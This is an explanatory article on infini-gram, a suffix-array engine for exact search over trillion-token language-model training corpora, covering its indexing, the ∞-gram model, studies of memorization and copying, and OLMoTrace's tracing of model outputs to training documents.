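# Infini-gram: exact search over trillions of tokens of language-model training text

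## How does infini-gram search trillions of tokens in milliseconds?

Infini-gram is a search engine for the text that developers use to train large language models. A user types a string of any length, and the engine returns how many times and where that exact string occurs in a collection. Jiacheng Liu, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, built it with four colleagues there and at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. They released it in January 2024.

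A language model learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next token in a very large collection of documents, called a corpus. A token is a word or part of a word, which the computer stores as a number. A run of n consecutive tokens is an n-gram, so "natural language processing" is a 3-gram if each word is a single token.

Recent open training corpora typically hold between 3 and 15 trillion tokens, according to *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025). Reading even 1.4 trillion tokens, at five per second without a break, would take almost 9,000 years, so nobody who trains a model has read all the text it learned from. Even checking whether the text contains a certain paragraph takes a lot of computation if it means scanning the whole corpus.

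Before infini-gram, the usual method was to build a table of counts. A program reads the corpus once, records each distinct n-gram with its frequency, and then answers queries from the table. This works for short n-grams, but the number of distinct sequences grows almost exponentially with n. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the 5-gram table for a 1.4-trillion-token corpus at 28 terabytes. Most builders of such tables therefore stopped at n = 5 and left out the rare sequences. But five tokens is less than a short sentence, and anyone tracing a quotation needs the rare sequences.

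### The suffix array

Infini-gram stores the text itself and a suffix array instead of a table of counts. Udi Manber and Gene Myers described suffix arrays in 1990. A suffix here is everything from some position in a text to its end, so a text of six letters has six suffixes. The suffix array lists the starting positions of the suffixes, ordered alphabetically by suffix.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the toy string "aabaca". With positions counted from 0, the sorted suffixes look like this:

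| Rank | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | a |
| 1 | 0 | aabaca |
| 2 | 1 | abaca |
| 3 | 3 | aca |
| 4 | 2 | baca |
| 5 | 4 | ca |

The suffix array is the middle column: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. The right-hand column doesn't need to be stored, since the computer can read any suffix by going to its starting position in the original string.

Suppose the query is "a". Every occurrence of "a" starts a suffix, and sorting has placed all the suffixes that start with "a" together, at ranks 0 to 3. The engine only has to find the two ends of that block. It uses binary search, which repeatedly checks near the middle of a range and discards the half that can't contain the answer. To find where the block ends, it first checks rank 3 ("aca"), which starts with "a", so the block ends there or later. It then checks rank 5 ("ca") and rank 4 ("baca"), which are both past the block, so the block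 ends at rank 3. A similar search finds that the block starts at rank 0. It therefore contains four suffixes, which means "a" occurs four times.

The search that counts a query also finds its locations. The entries at ranks 0 to 3 are 5, 0, 1 and 3, which are the four positions of "a" in the string. Longer queries work the same way. The suffixes inside a block are sorted by what comes next, so "ab" occupies only rank 2 and "ac" only rank 3. The block for a longer query lies inside the block for its opening characters, so an engine that has just counted "a" can look for "ab" within four entries instead of six.

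This saves no work with six letters, but it does with large texts, because doubling the text adds only one step to the search. For 1.4 trillion tokens, finding each end of the block takes about forty steps. In one trillion-token corpus, the words "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" appear 42 times, and checking the 42 neighbouring entries shows that the next word is always "Approach", which completes the title of a textbook.

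Unlike the toy, a real index sorts token numbers byte by byte, so its order doesn't look alphabetical. The search still works because it only requires identical sequences to be next to each other.

### Seven bytes per token

For a corpus of between about 2 billion and 500 billion tokens, the index takes 7 bytes per token, which is 3.5 times the size of the tokenized text alone. The text takes 2 of those bytes, which can hold 65,536 different values, enough for a vocabulary of up to 65,535 tokens plus a reserved marker between documents. The other 5 bytes are for the suffix array, which has one entry per token. Each entry must be able to point anywhere in the text, which is 2N bytes long for N tokens, so it needs log₂(2N) bits, rounded up to whole bytes.

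At that rate a 1.4-trillion-token corpus needs about 10 terabytes, roughly a third of what the 5-gram table would take, and the index covers every n. Five trillion tokens need 35 terabytes. Liu and colleagues also estimated the size of an explicit table with the same information. A document of m tokens contains about m²/2 n-grams of all lengths, so D documents with N tokens in total contain at least N²/(2D). For their 5 trillion tokens in 6 billion documents, that is about 2 quadrillion entries, most of them long and therefore almost certainly distinct.

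The indexes that the team offers for download are mostly close to their calculated sizes. RedPajama, at 1.39 trillion tokens, should take up 8.8 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes) and is listed at 8.9. Dolma v1.7, a later corpus, should take up 16.6 but is listed at 20. The difference is probably metadata, such as each document's source and web address, which Liu and colleagues had called negligible.

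Building the index is the most demanding step. The sorting algorithm constantly jumps between distant parts of the text, so the text has to be in working memory, and few machines have room for several terabytes there. Infini-gram therefore splits the corpus into pieces, called shards, and builds a suffix array for each. Its *Indexing Custom Datasets* guide limits each shard to about 500 billion tokens, the most that 5-byte pointers can address, and to 80% of the machine's memory. Indexing RedPajama took about 48 hours on one machine with 128 processors and a tebibyte of memory. In *SoftMatcha 2*, an outside team (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) took 61 hours to index another corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens with infini-gram on a comparable rented machine.

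Sharding works because counts can be added. A phrase that occurs 10 times in one shard and 5 times in another occurs 15 times in total, and the same holds for whole corpora as long as they do not overlap. Counts can also be subtracted, so an engineer who deletes a small batch of toxic documents from a corpus can index that batch and subtract its counts from those of the full index, without sorting trillions of tokens again.

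The published figures show how much work this saves. OLMo 2 is a family of language models that Ai2 releases with their training data. The searchable index for its 32-billion-parameter chat model covers 4,610,629,088,477 tokens, exactly the sum of three indexes on the download list: one for a huge web crawl, one for the rest of the first training stage, and one of only 268 gibibytes for the later stages. The total for the 13-billion-parameter model is the sum of the same two large indexes and a different small one.

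### Searching from disk

The ten-terabyte index does not fit in working memory at query time either, so it stays on a solid-state disk. Searching it uses no graphics processor, and Liu and colleagues ran their speed tests on a single machine with eight processor cores. Disks are slower to read than memory, and binary search adds to the delay because each step reads from an unpredictable location. Almost all of the engineering went into hiding that delay. The engine searches all shards in parallel, looking for both ends of the block at the same time. It also has the operating system start fetching the parts of the files it is likely to need next. This early fetching alone made queries about five times faster.

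On RedPajama, split into eight shards, counting the occurrences of a single token took 9 milliseconds on average, and counting those of a sequence of 2 to 1,000 tokens took 18 to 20 milliseconds. A thousand-token query takes about as long as a two-token query because the computer reads from disk in pages of about 4,000 bytes, and a thousand tokens fill only half a page. Comparing the tokens once they are in memory takes almost no time.

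Yoneda and colleagues independently tested infini-gram on their own corpus, using a much larger machine and queries of at most ten tokens, and 95% of answers arrived within 11 milliseconds. Their own exact search method, which reads from the disk only once per query, took 0.34 milliseconds, 33 times less. However, its index takes up 21.6 terabytes, including the raw text, compared with 9.9 for infini-gram's. It also limits queries to a maximum length set when the index is built, whereas infini-gram accepts queries of any length.

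Liu wrote the first version of the public service in Python and had to rewrite it in C++ for speed. Under heavy traffic, the operating system's bookkeeping data about the files on disk grew until it crashed the server. By October 2025, the service had answered more than 800 million queries from other people's programs.

### What users can search, and how

The first indexes covered four corpora: Dolma, Ai2's own collection, with 3 trillion tokens; RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model, with 1.4 trillion; the Pile, with 380 billion; and C4, a cleaned web crawl on which Google trained its T5 model, with 200 billion. infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation now lists 13 indexes, the largest with 4.6 trillion tokens. Several overlap, so adding their sizes would count some text more than once. The team announced in infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024) that version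 1.7 of the Dolma index would replace the original, version 1.6, that July. Only a small sample of the old version remains on the list, so readers can no longer use the public service to check counts quoted from the full index.

The engine also retrieves documents. Each entry in the block points to a position in the text, and a second, much smaller list of document boundaries shows where the surrounding document begins and ends. The engine returns an excerpt by default, which is sensible because some documents run to 20 million tokens.

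The engine also turns counts into probabilities. In the Pile's validation set, a small part held out of the training text for testing models, "natural language" occurs 257 times and "natural language processing" 76 times, so the chance that "processing" follows "natural language" is 76/257, or about 30%. The ∞-gram language model, which gave the engine its name, uses ratios like this one.

Users can combine phrases with AND and OR, but the answers are less dependable than for a single phrase. A suffix array finds one sequence at a time, so for an AND query the engine has to go through the occurrences of each phrase and check which lie close together, by default within 100 tokens. Raising that limit to 1,000 tokens increases the number of times "natural language processing" and "deep learning" occur together in the Pile's validation set from 6 to 14. When a phrase has more than 50,000 occurrences,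 the engine checks a random sample and extrapolates.

Examples in infini-gram's *Python Package* documentation show how far off sampled counts for AND queries can be. With the default setting, "this" AND "that" returns 982,128 joint occurrences, but the exact number is 480,107. For two common words that rarely occur together, such as "birds" and "oil", the sample can miss every joint occurrence and the query can return zero. The engine marks these results as approximate, and the count of a single phrase is always exact, but a researcher who relies on AND queries for frequent words should raise the sampling limit first.

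The Python package runs the same engine on a user's own computer, without the public service's caps on sampling. Small indexes are free to download. For large ones, users pay the cloud provider's transfer fee of about 9 cents per gigabyte, so downloading RedPajama costs between $800 and $900. The package's licence allows use by universities and non-profit institutions but not commercial use. Liu and others later built infini-gram mini for corpora too big for this approach. Its index is about twelve times smaller, and each query takes around a second.

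### Earlier tools

Earlier tools had already searched training text, at least one of them with a suffix array. Infini-gram mainly added scale, along with the probabilities.

In 2006, Google published a table of n-grams up to n = 5 from a trillion tokens of web text. It fits in 24 gigabytes because it includes only the frequent n-grams, 3.8 billion in all. It contains no documents, so a user who finds a phrase cannot see where it came from.

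Ai2 had a different tool a few months before infini-gram. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) examined ten corpora with ElasticSearch, a search engine built on an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. Such an index suits queries of a few words. Liu objects that classical search systems handle long exact phrases poorly, and that ElasticSearch costs far too much at the largest scale. Liu has a rival tool, but Elazar and colleagues had themselves named suffix arrays as an alternative and left them to later work. Their toolkit could also list the most common sequences in a corpus without anyone having to guess them first, which infini-gram's query types do not cover. They found this way that C4 contains a row of ten question marks about 9 million times.

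The closest forerunner is the search tool for ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte multilingual corpus behind the open model BLOOM. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of search. One ranks short passages by the words they share with the query. The other finds exact strings with a suffix array over the whole corpus, using code that Katherine Lee and colleagues wrote to remove duplicates from training data. Infini-gram builds its suffix arrays with an adaptation of that code. Liu and colleagues credit the ROOTS tool with both kinds of search but do not mention its suffix array.

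Data Portraits, also from 2023, uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether a given string was added to it, with a small risk of a false positive. The strings are 50 characters long, or about eight tokens. The method takes few resources to run, but it doesn't give counts or locations.

### Exact matches only

The engine finds a sequence of tokens if and only if the corpus contains the same tokens in the same order, so a search misses variants of a phrase. Yoneda and colleagues report that "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times in their corpus, while "olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times. Using the first count to estimate how often the corpus mentions such athletes would give a number more than a hundred times too low, and would also miss the British spelling "medallist".

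Unlike in ordinary text search, a match in infini-gram must begin and end at token boundaries, so a query for "a" counts the word "a" but not the letter inside other words. Many tokens also include the space before a word, so the same word straight after an opening bracket can be a different token and go uncounted. Infini-gram's count can therefore be somewhat too low, even for literal strings.

Yoneda and colleagues built their tool to address the first of these problems. It compares words by meaning, so a search for "olympics gold medalist" also finds silver medalists, and it allows for added or dropped words. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of such searches finish within 0.28 seconds. The tool still compares one word at a time, so it does not recognise that "U.S." and "United States" are the same country.

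## What do the longest matches show about prediction and memorization?

Infini-gram's counts are enough to build a language model without a neural network. To predict the next token, a program finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus and counts the tokens that follow it. Liu and colleagues named this the ∞-gram model because the context has no length limit. They used it to measure how well existing text predicts new text and to improve the predictions of neural models. Other researchers have since used long matches to estimate how much language models copy.

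### The ∞-gram model

If s is the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus, the model gives a token w this probability:

P(w | prompt) = count(s followed by w) / count(s)

The effective n is one plus the length of s in tokens. Suppose a prompt ends with "she borrowed Artificial Intelligence, A Modern", and no ending of the prompt that includes "borrowed" appears in the corpus. The model then uses only the title words. "Approach" follows all 42 of their occurrences, so it gets a probability of 42/42, or 1, and every other token gets 0. Liu and colleagues call an estimate sparse when the corpus contains only one continuation, as it does here. The estimate of 76/257 for "processing" after "natural language" is not sparse.

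Older n-gram models also shorten the context, a step called backoff, but they do it separately for each candidate token. Suppose a long context occurs ten times, always before "x", so "x" gets a probability of 1. Because "y" never follows that context, an older model shortens it until "y" does, and gives "y" a probability of perhaps 0.2. The two probabilities already add up to 1.2, so the model needs a further correction to bring the total back to 1. The ∞-gram model chooses one context before it considers any candidate. It divides every candidate's count by the same total, so the probabilities add up to 1. However, most tokens get a probability of exactly zero, including some that turn out to be right.

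### Predicting human text

Liu and colleagues tested the ∞-gram model on 50 documents from each part of the Pile's validation set, cutting each document at 1,024 tokens. The model used the Pile's training set, about 360 billion tokens, to predict each token in these documents. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the true next token a probability above one half. The model was right for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same data.

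The ∞-gram model's advantage over the 5-gram model comes from the extra context. More than 90% of the tokens had an effective n of at least 5, and the median was 7, so a 5-gram model usually discards usable context. Once the effective n reached 16, the ∞-gram model was right more than 75% of the time. Sparse estimates covered over half of all tokens and were also right 75% of the time. Accuracy depended little on how often the matching context occurred in the corpus.

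The model was good at completing words and phrases that had already begun, such as the later tokens of "hippopotamus", the "in" after "born", or "Trinity College" once the text had reached "educated at Tr". It was poor at predicting the first token of a name, which usually requires knowing a fact. The 47% therefore reflects how much of ordinary writing is routine more than it reflects the factual knowledge in the corpus.

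Such a test is of little use if the test documents are also in the corpus, because the model can copy the answers. Liu and colleagues removed every training document in which at least 80% of the 13-grams also occurred in the test data, a total of 0.6% of the Pile's documents. This rule removes duplicates, but it can leave in a long page that quotes a short test document in full, since the quotation may be only a small part of the page.

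In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) truncated validation documents from the unfiltered Pile to 1,000 tokens. They found that 25% shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and that for 2.4% the entire truncated text appeared there. Liu and colleagues' filter must have removed some of this overlap, but they did not report how much remained.

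### Adding the counts to a neural model

The ∞-gram model and neural models fail on different tokens. Where Meta's Llama-2 gave the true next token a very low probability, the ∞-gram model was still right more than 20% of the time, and about half the time when its estimate was sparse. Liu and colleagues therefore took a weighted average of the two:

P = λ · P(∞-gram) + (1 − λ) · P(neural)

They used one weight λ for sparse estimates and another for the rest, and tuned both on validation data. They measured the result by perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text; a perplexity of 1 is perfect. Their percentages give the share of the gap between the original perplexity and 1 that the combination closes. For example, a fall from 4.65 to 4.20 closes 0.45 of a 3.65 gap, or 12%.

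| Neural model | Test text | Corpus for the ∞-gram model | Perplexity alone | Combined | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILO, 1.3B | Enron emails | Pile | 15.71 | 4.85 | 73% |
| GPT-2, 1.6B | Pile | Pile | 14.61 | 9.93 | 34% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3B | Pile | Pile | 8.61 | 7.36 | 16% |
| Llama-2, 70B | Pile | Pile | 4.65 | 4.20 | 12% |
| Llama-2, 70B | Pile | Pile and RedPajama | 4.65 | 3.95 | 19% |
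| Llama-2, 13B | Pile | Pile and RedPajama | 5.43 | 4.42 | 23% |
| Llama-2, 13B | Wikipedia articles from April to August 2023 | Pile and RedPajama | 4.64 to 5.64 | 4.46 to 5.48 | 0% to 6% |

The paper's headline figure of 73% comes from a small model in an unusually favourable setting. This version of SILO was trained only on public-domain text and tested on emails from the energy company Enron. Its training data contained little similar text, while the Pile holds hundreds of thousands of other Enron emails, many of which presumably quote or forward one another. Similarly, GPT-2 gained about twice as much as GPT-Neo because GPT-Neo had already been trained on the Pile. Almost all of the improvement came from the part of the corpus that contained the same kind of text as the test.

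The last row of the table is the most important. It shows a test that Liu and colleagues ran on Wikipedia articles newer than either corpus, to answer doubts about their filter. The combination still helped in four months out of five, but the gain shrank from 23% on the Pile to between 0% and 6%. The most likely explanation is that much of the larger gain came from passages that the Pile's test set shares with the corpus, such as quotations, templates and partial copies. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the Pile contains many kinds of text besides Wikipedia, some of which may be more repetitive.

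Liu and colleagues also replaced the two fixed weights with a random forest, a statistical model that set the weight for each token from the lengths and frequencies of the matching endings. The gain on new articles rose to between 3% and 20%. The neural model's own scores differ between the two tests, so the gains are not strictly comparable. Still, fixed weights probably ignore some of the information in the matches.

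Combining the ∞-gram model with a neural language model improved perplexity, but in preliminary experiments it did not seem to help open-ended generation and could harm it. This is because the ∞-gram model sometimes predicts a completely irrelevant token, and the text then goes off topic. A perplexity test does not reveal this problem because each prediction starts from the real text, so a bad one affects the score only once. In generation, the bad token becomes part of the prompt for everything after it.

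These results are from 2024, on models that were not new even then, and don't show how much a current model would gain. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, later used n-gram lookup in a public contest to train a small model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Brunborg built a table of which tokens follow each n-gram in 37 billion tokens of text, and gave the model the most common of these next tokens as hints during training. The record fell from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 seconds.

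The network learns how much weight to give each hint, whereas Liu and colleagues used fixed weights. On passages that occur only one to five times in the table's source text, including some from *Moby-Dick*, the loss was between 3.4 and 4.6 and fell to below 0.2, which is close to perfect prediction. But most of the total gain came from ordinary short phrases such as birthday wishes.

Other developers build the lookup into the network. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a design that uses the last few tokens to look up learned vectors in a table, which adds capacity with almost no extra computation. *Lngram* (2026) reports that a related memory raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 48.5% to 49.5%. These tables store what the network has learned about an n-gram rather than its counts, so they can't show a reader where a prediction came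 from.

### Text written by models

Liu and colleagues ran the same analysis on machine-written text. They had neural models continue each Pile document from its first 50 tokens, then checked how well the ∞-gram model predicted the continuation. They compared several ways of choosing the next token, including greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, and nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the smallest group of tokens that together reach a set probability. Nucleus sampling produced text with the effective n closest to that of human writing.

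Text generated by greedy decoding had longer matches than human text, and larger models produced slightly longer matches than smaller ones. Liu and colleagues interpret both results as signs of memorization. They may be right, but bland text should also have long matches. A model that always picks the most likely token will produce many common phrases, whether or not it has stored any particular document.

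Liu and colleagues also found a pattern that they could not explain. Under greedy decoding, agreement with the ∞-gram model jumped up and down as effective n increased. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, it dropped at regular intervals, at an effective n of 20, 24, 28 and 32. The p-value is below 10⁻⁹⁹, although the test treats tokens as independent and neighbouring tokens in a text are not. They suspect that the cause is the positional embeddings, which encode each token's place in a Transformer's input sequence, but they did not test this and invited others to investigate.

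Some later work compares neural models with the ∞-gram model. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) measures "distributional memorization", the correlation between a neural model's probabilities and those of an n-gram model built from its training data. It found significant distributional memorization for trivia questions but not for school mathematics problems. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses the ∞-gram version of the measure. A high correlation means that a model follows the statistics of its corpus, which it can do without storing any passage word for word.

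### How much do models copy?

Merrill and colleagues addressed copying more directly. They built an index called Rusty-DAWG, which stores the corpus as a graph instead of a suffix array. Its search time does not grow with the corpus, but it takes up about four times as much space as infini-gram's index. They indexed the full Pile and studied the Pythia models, which were trained on it, so any match was with training data. For comparison, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected.

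Of the 10-grams that the largest Pythia model wrote, 93% were new, compared with 98% in the human text. For runs of up to four tokens, the model's text was slightly more novel than the human text. Larger models wrote less novel text, and greedy decoding cut the share of new 10-grams to 69%. Both results agree with Liu and colleagues. But the greedy text never matched the Pile for more than 19 tokens in a row, which looks more like stock phrasing than copying from a document. This is weak evidence, since greedy decoding without a prompt always produces the same text. The long copies that Merrill and colleagues found were often boilerplate, such as a 64-token passage from a software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile.

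In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) used infini-gram to search RedPajama and turned the matches into a score called the Creativity Index. For each length L in a range, they calculate the share of a text's words that are not in any matching sequence of L or more words, then add up the shares. A higher score means less overlap with the web. The search needs at most two lookups per word, because if a sequence occurs in the corpus, so does the same sequence without its first word.

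Lu and colleagues compared excerpts from novels, poems and famous speeches with text that five models, including ChatGPT and Llama-2 Chat, wrote from an opening sentence. The human writers scored 52% higher for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches, an average of 66%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. When close paraphrases were also counted, the gap for novels rose to 102.5%. Matches in machine text also came from fewer sources, with 13 web documents enough to cover half of a typical text, compared with 41 for human writing.

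The comparison favours the humans in two ways. Their works are often online, so Lu and colleagues had to exclude every web document that copied or quoted them, but they made no such exclusion for the models. The humans were also mostly accomplished writers. However, closed models look more original than they are because their private training data is not in RedPajama. Lu and colleagues also warn that overlap does not prove that a model memorized a particular document, since the same fragment may occur in many.

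They also report that training on human preferences lowered the index by 30%, which seems to conflict with a later result. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) used infini-gram to check creative writing against the Pile. They found matches for 17.3% of 11-grams from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, but only 8.7% of those from Tulu 3, a version trained to follow instructions. The two studies used different models and corpora, but they also measured matches of different lengths. Preference training may make a model use common short phrases more often and repeat fewer long passages, which would lower both the Creativity Index and the share of 11-grams with a match.

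Chen and colleagues' own method trains a model to prefer paraphrases to passages it has memorized. It cut the base model's overlap to 12.9%, but the model also lost most of its ability to recite famous texts on request.

Copying also depends heavily on the prompt. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, indexed the training data of three open models with infini-gram, including about 6 trillion tokens for OLMo 3 32B. They counted outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with that data. Fewer than 1% did after everyday sentences, compared with 9% to 14% after the opening of a training document. With no prompt, OLMo 3 reached 41.4%, but 72 of the 100 OLMo 3 matches they inspected were code and coding exercises. All three were base models, not yet trained for chat. For chat models, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction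 of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a few answers to ordinary requests consisted almost entirely of text from the web, often joined from several sources.

### Stock phrases and altered copies

Barmina and colleagues chose 50 tokens because short matches happen by chance. Even their prompts, which did not appear as whole sentences in the training data, contained matching runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) tests whether a model, given the beginning of a passage, completes the rest word for word, both for training text and for comparable text it has never seen. OLMo 2 32B completed unseen 10-token endings about 24% as often as endings from its training data. It could not have memorized the unseen ones, so they must have been predictable. At 50 tokens, Barmina and colleagues report rates from the same work of 0.02%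 for unseen text and 0.74% for training text.

Exact matching also misses altered copies. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers removed every exact occurrence of 1,000 sequences that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had memorized from the training data, then trained the model again. The retrained model could still complete more than 60% of them verbatim. An exact search of the new training data would find none of these sequences, so a user might conclude that the model had composed them. Some were probably predictable, and others may have survived in the data as slightly different copies.

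The model's output can also differ slightly from the original. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 tokens of a training text and calculated the probability that the models would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least one in a thousand. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, 1.42% of passages were extractable word for word. Allowing up to five tokens to be changed, added or dropped raised this to 2.57%. The rate for articles newer than the model stayed near zero, so the increase was not just due to chance matches.

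The difference was larger for *The Great Gatsby*. Llama-2 70B could reproduce 4,324 passages of the novel word for word or nearly so, and a verbatim test would have missed 1,606 of them. For 1,289 of those, the probability of the exact wording was zero. Many of the changes are trivial. In one case, the model had a 78% chance of writing a passage with an extra space after a dash.

In an infini-gram search, a change like that splits one long match into two shorter ones. A copied 90-token passage with one altered token in the middle becomes two matches of about 45 tokens, and a study that counts only matches of 50 or more tokens would record no copying.

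## How does open training data let a model's words be traced to their sources?

When Lu and colleagues searched RedPajama for ChatGPT's phrases, they could miss matches in OpenAI's private data and find matches on pages that ChatGPT never saw. Google's Gemini app has a similar problem when it checks an answer against Google Search. Liu, Blanton and colleagues point out in *OLMoTrace* (2025) that search results change in real time and are not the text Gemini learned from.

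Tracing a model's words requires its training text, which can't be read from its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Meta lets people download Llama-2, but not the text it was trained on. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) names three families of models that are open enough for tracing: OLMo, Pythia and the models trained on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. A company could use its private training data to trace a closed model's output, but nobody outside could check the result.

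### Dolma and OLMo

Ai2 released the Dolma dataset so that outside researchers could study how training text shapes a model. The dataset contains text from web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, Reddit posts and encyclopedias, and Ai2 trained its first OLMo models on it.

Developers train a model in stages, and a complete search has to cover all of them. For the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, pre-training used 4.575 trillion tokens from about 3.1 billion documents. Mid-training added 34 billion tokens that were not already in the pre-training data. Post-training, which turns the model into a chat assistant, used 1.6 billion tokens of example conversations, comparisons between answers, and problems with checkable solutions. The total is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

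Some public indexes leave out data from a stage of training. The study in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used an index of only OLMo 2's pre-training data, so its counts miss text used in later training. The study also guarded against false zeros, since a server that is down can look like a corpus with no matches. Before each batch of queries, the researchers searched for "It is a truth universally acknowledged", a phrase they knew was in the corpus, and recorded no results if the count was zero.

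Apertus, another model with open data, has a larger gap. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) reports an ElasticSearch index of 8.6 trillion of the model's 15.2 trillion training tokens. A phrase missing from that index may still be in the other 6.6 trillion.

OLMoTrace, which Ai2 launched in April 2025, searches the data from all of a model's training stages. The 2025 paper lists three supported models, which share their pre-training and mid-training data and differ slightly in post-training. Ai2 has since released OLMo 3 with a new corpus, Dolma 3. Barmina and colleagues used 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours to index its pre-training data, and their index fills 52 terabytes.

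### From a response to its documents

OLMoTrace runs on the Ai2 Playground, a website where people can chat with Ai2's models. It highlights parts of a response that occur verbatim in the training data and lists documents that contain them. OLMoTrace searches only after the model has finished its answer, so it doesn't affect what the model writes. Some other chatbots that show sources retrieve documents first and then write an answer from them.

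OLMoTrace works in five steps. It first finds every matching span, a run of tokens in the response that occurs at least once in the training data. A span must begin and end with whole words, and it can't contain a full stop or a line break except at its end. OLMoTrace also drops any span that lies inside a longer one. Because no span can continue into the next sentence, a model that copied a whole paragraph would produce several separate matches.

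Most responses contain too many spans to display, so the second step keeps the least probable ones. OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data and keeps the spans with the smallest products. Four tokens that each make up a thousandth of the corpus give a product of 10⁻¹², the same as six tokens that each make up a hundredth. A short run of rare words can therefore rank as high as a longer run of common ones. The number of spans kept is 5% of the response's length in tokens, rounded up, or 23 for a response of 458 tokens. Since this limit doesn't depend on how much of the response matches the training data, the number of highlights is a poor measure of how much the model copied.

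Third, the engine fetches up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more. Fourth, it merges overlapping spans into a single highlight, and excerpts from the same document into a single entry. This makes the page tidier, but a merged highlight is not a verbatim match. Suppose the training data contains "a cold and windy night" and "windy night in March", but not "a cold and windy night in March". A response with that longer phrase could get one highlight for all of it. The full text of a merged highlight can't occur in the training data, because the first step would then have found it as one span. Users can see the actual matches by selecting a document, which narrows the highlights to the spans found in that document.

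The last step ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores to documents sharing many of the query's rarer words. The query is the user's prompt and the whole response. Stronger colours mark the documents with higher scores and the spans they contain.

### One lookup per starting position

Finding the spans is the slowest part. A response of 458 tokens has about 105,000 possible spans, but OLMoTrace can find the longest match from each starting token with a single lookup, so it needs only 458 lookups.

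Starting at each token, the engine searches the suffix array for the rest of the response. The corpus rarely contains all of that text, but the search still ends where the text would belong in the sorted list. Sorting puts texts with the same beginning together, so the longest match is next to that place. The engine compares the text with the two neighbouring entries and takes the longer match.

Suppose the training text is the toy string "aabaca" from earlier and the response is "abb". In the sorted list, the response would go between "abaca" and "aca". It shares two letters with "abaca" and one with "aca", so the longest match from the first letter is "ab". From the second letter, the engine looks for "bb", which would go between "baca" and "ca", and the longest match is "b". OLMoTrace discards this match because it lies inside "ab". From the third letter, the longest match is again "b",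 but OLMoTrace keeps it because the third letter is not part of "ab".

The real index has 12 shards, so the engine does this in all of them and takes the longest match overall. Each search takes about 40 steps, and each step reads once from the suffix array and once from the text:

40 steps × 2 reads × 12 shards = 960 disk reads per token

Ai2's disks can handle 80,000 reads per second, so 100 tokens take about 1.2 seconds and a 458-token response should take 5.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 4.46 seconds for responses averaging 458 tokens, which includes fetching the documents but not the merging and ranking. The measured time was probably shorter because some of the data was already in memory.

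With so many searches running at once, the number of reads the disks can handle becomes the limit. Liu and colleagues therefore turned off infini-gram's early fetching, which makes extra reads that may be useless. The machine has 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of solid-state disks.

Liu and colleagues describe OLMoTrace as fully open-source, but Barmina and colleagues found that Ai2 had released only the code that connects to infini-gram. They wrote their own version, SimpleTrace, to trace large batches of text. It finds the same longest matches and is about 19 times faster on verbatim text from Dolma 3.

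### How relevant are the documents?

A document can share a phrase with a response and still be about something else. To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues took 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use of the Playground, and an expert rated the top five documents for each conversation from 0 to 3 for relevance. If the question was about breast cancer symptoms, a page on heart attack symptoms would get 0, a page on cancer in general would get 1, a page on a side effect of breast cancer treatment would get 2, and a page on a symptom of breast cancer would get 3. The top-ranked documents averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43.

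Liu and colleagues then switched to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the judge. Its scores for the same documents were slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, and correlated with the expert's at 0.73. They used GPT-4o to improve the settings. For example, keeping the least probable spans instead of the longest raised the share of first documents rated relevant (a score of 2 or 3) from 57.1% to 64.3%.

With the final settings, the first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Of the first documents, 63.3% were relevant, and the rest were on a different topic or only loosely related. GPT-4o gave all of these ratings, and Liu and colleagues tuned the settings on the same 98 conversations, so results on new conversations may be worse. The ratings measure whether a document is on topic, not whether the model learned anything from it.

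### Three examples

In one of three examples from Liu and colleagues, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data. The user can open a matching document and usually follow a link to the original web page, which makes the claim quick to check. The match shows only that someone had written these words before, so a popular myth would also have many matches, and a true statement in new words might have none.

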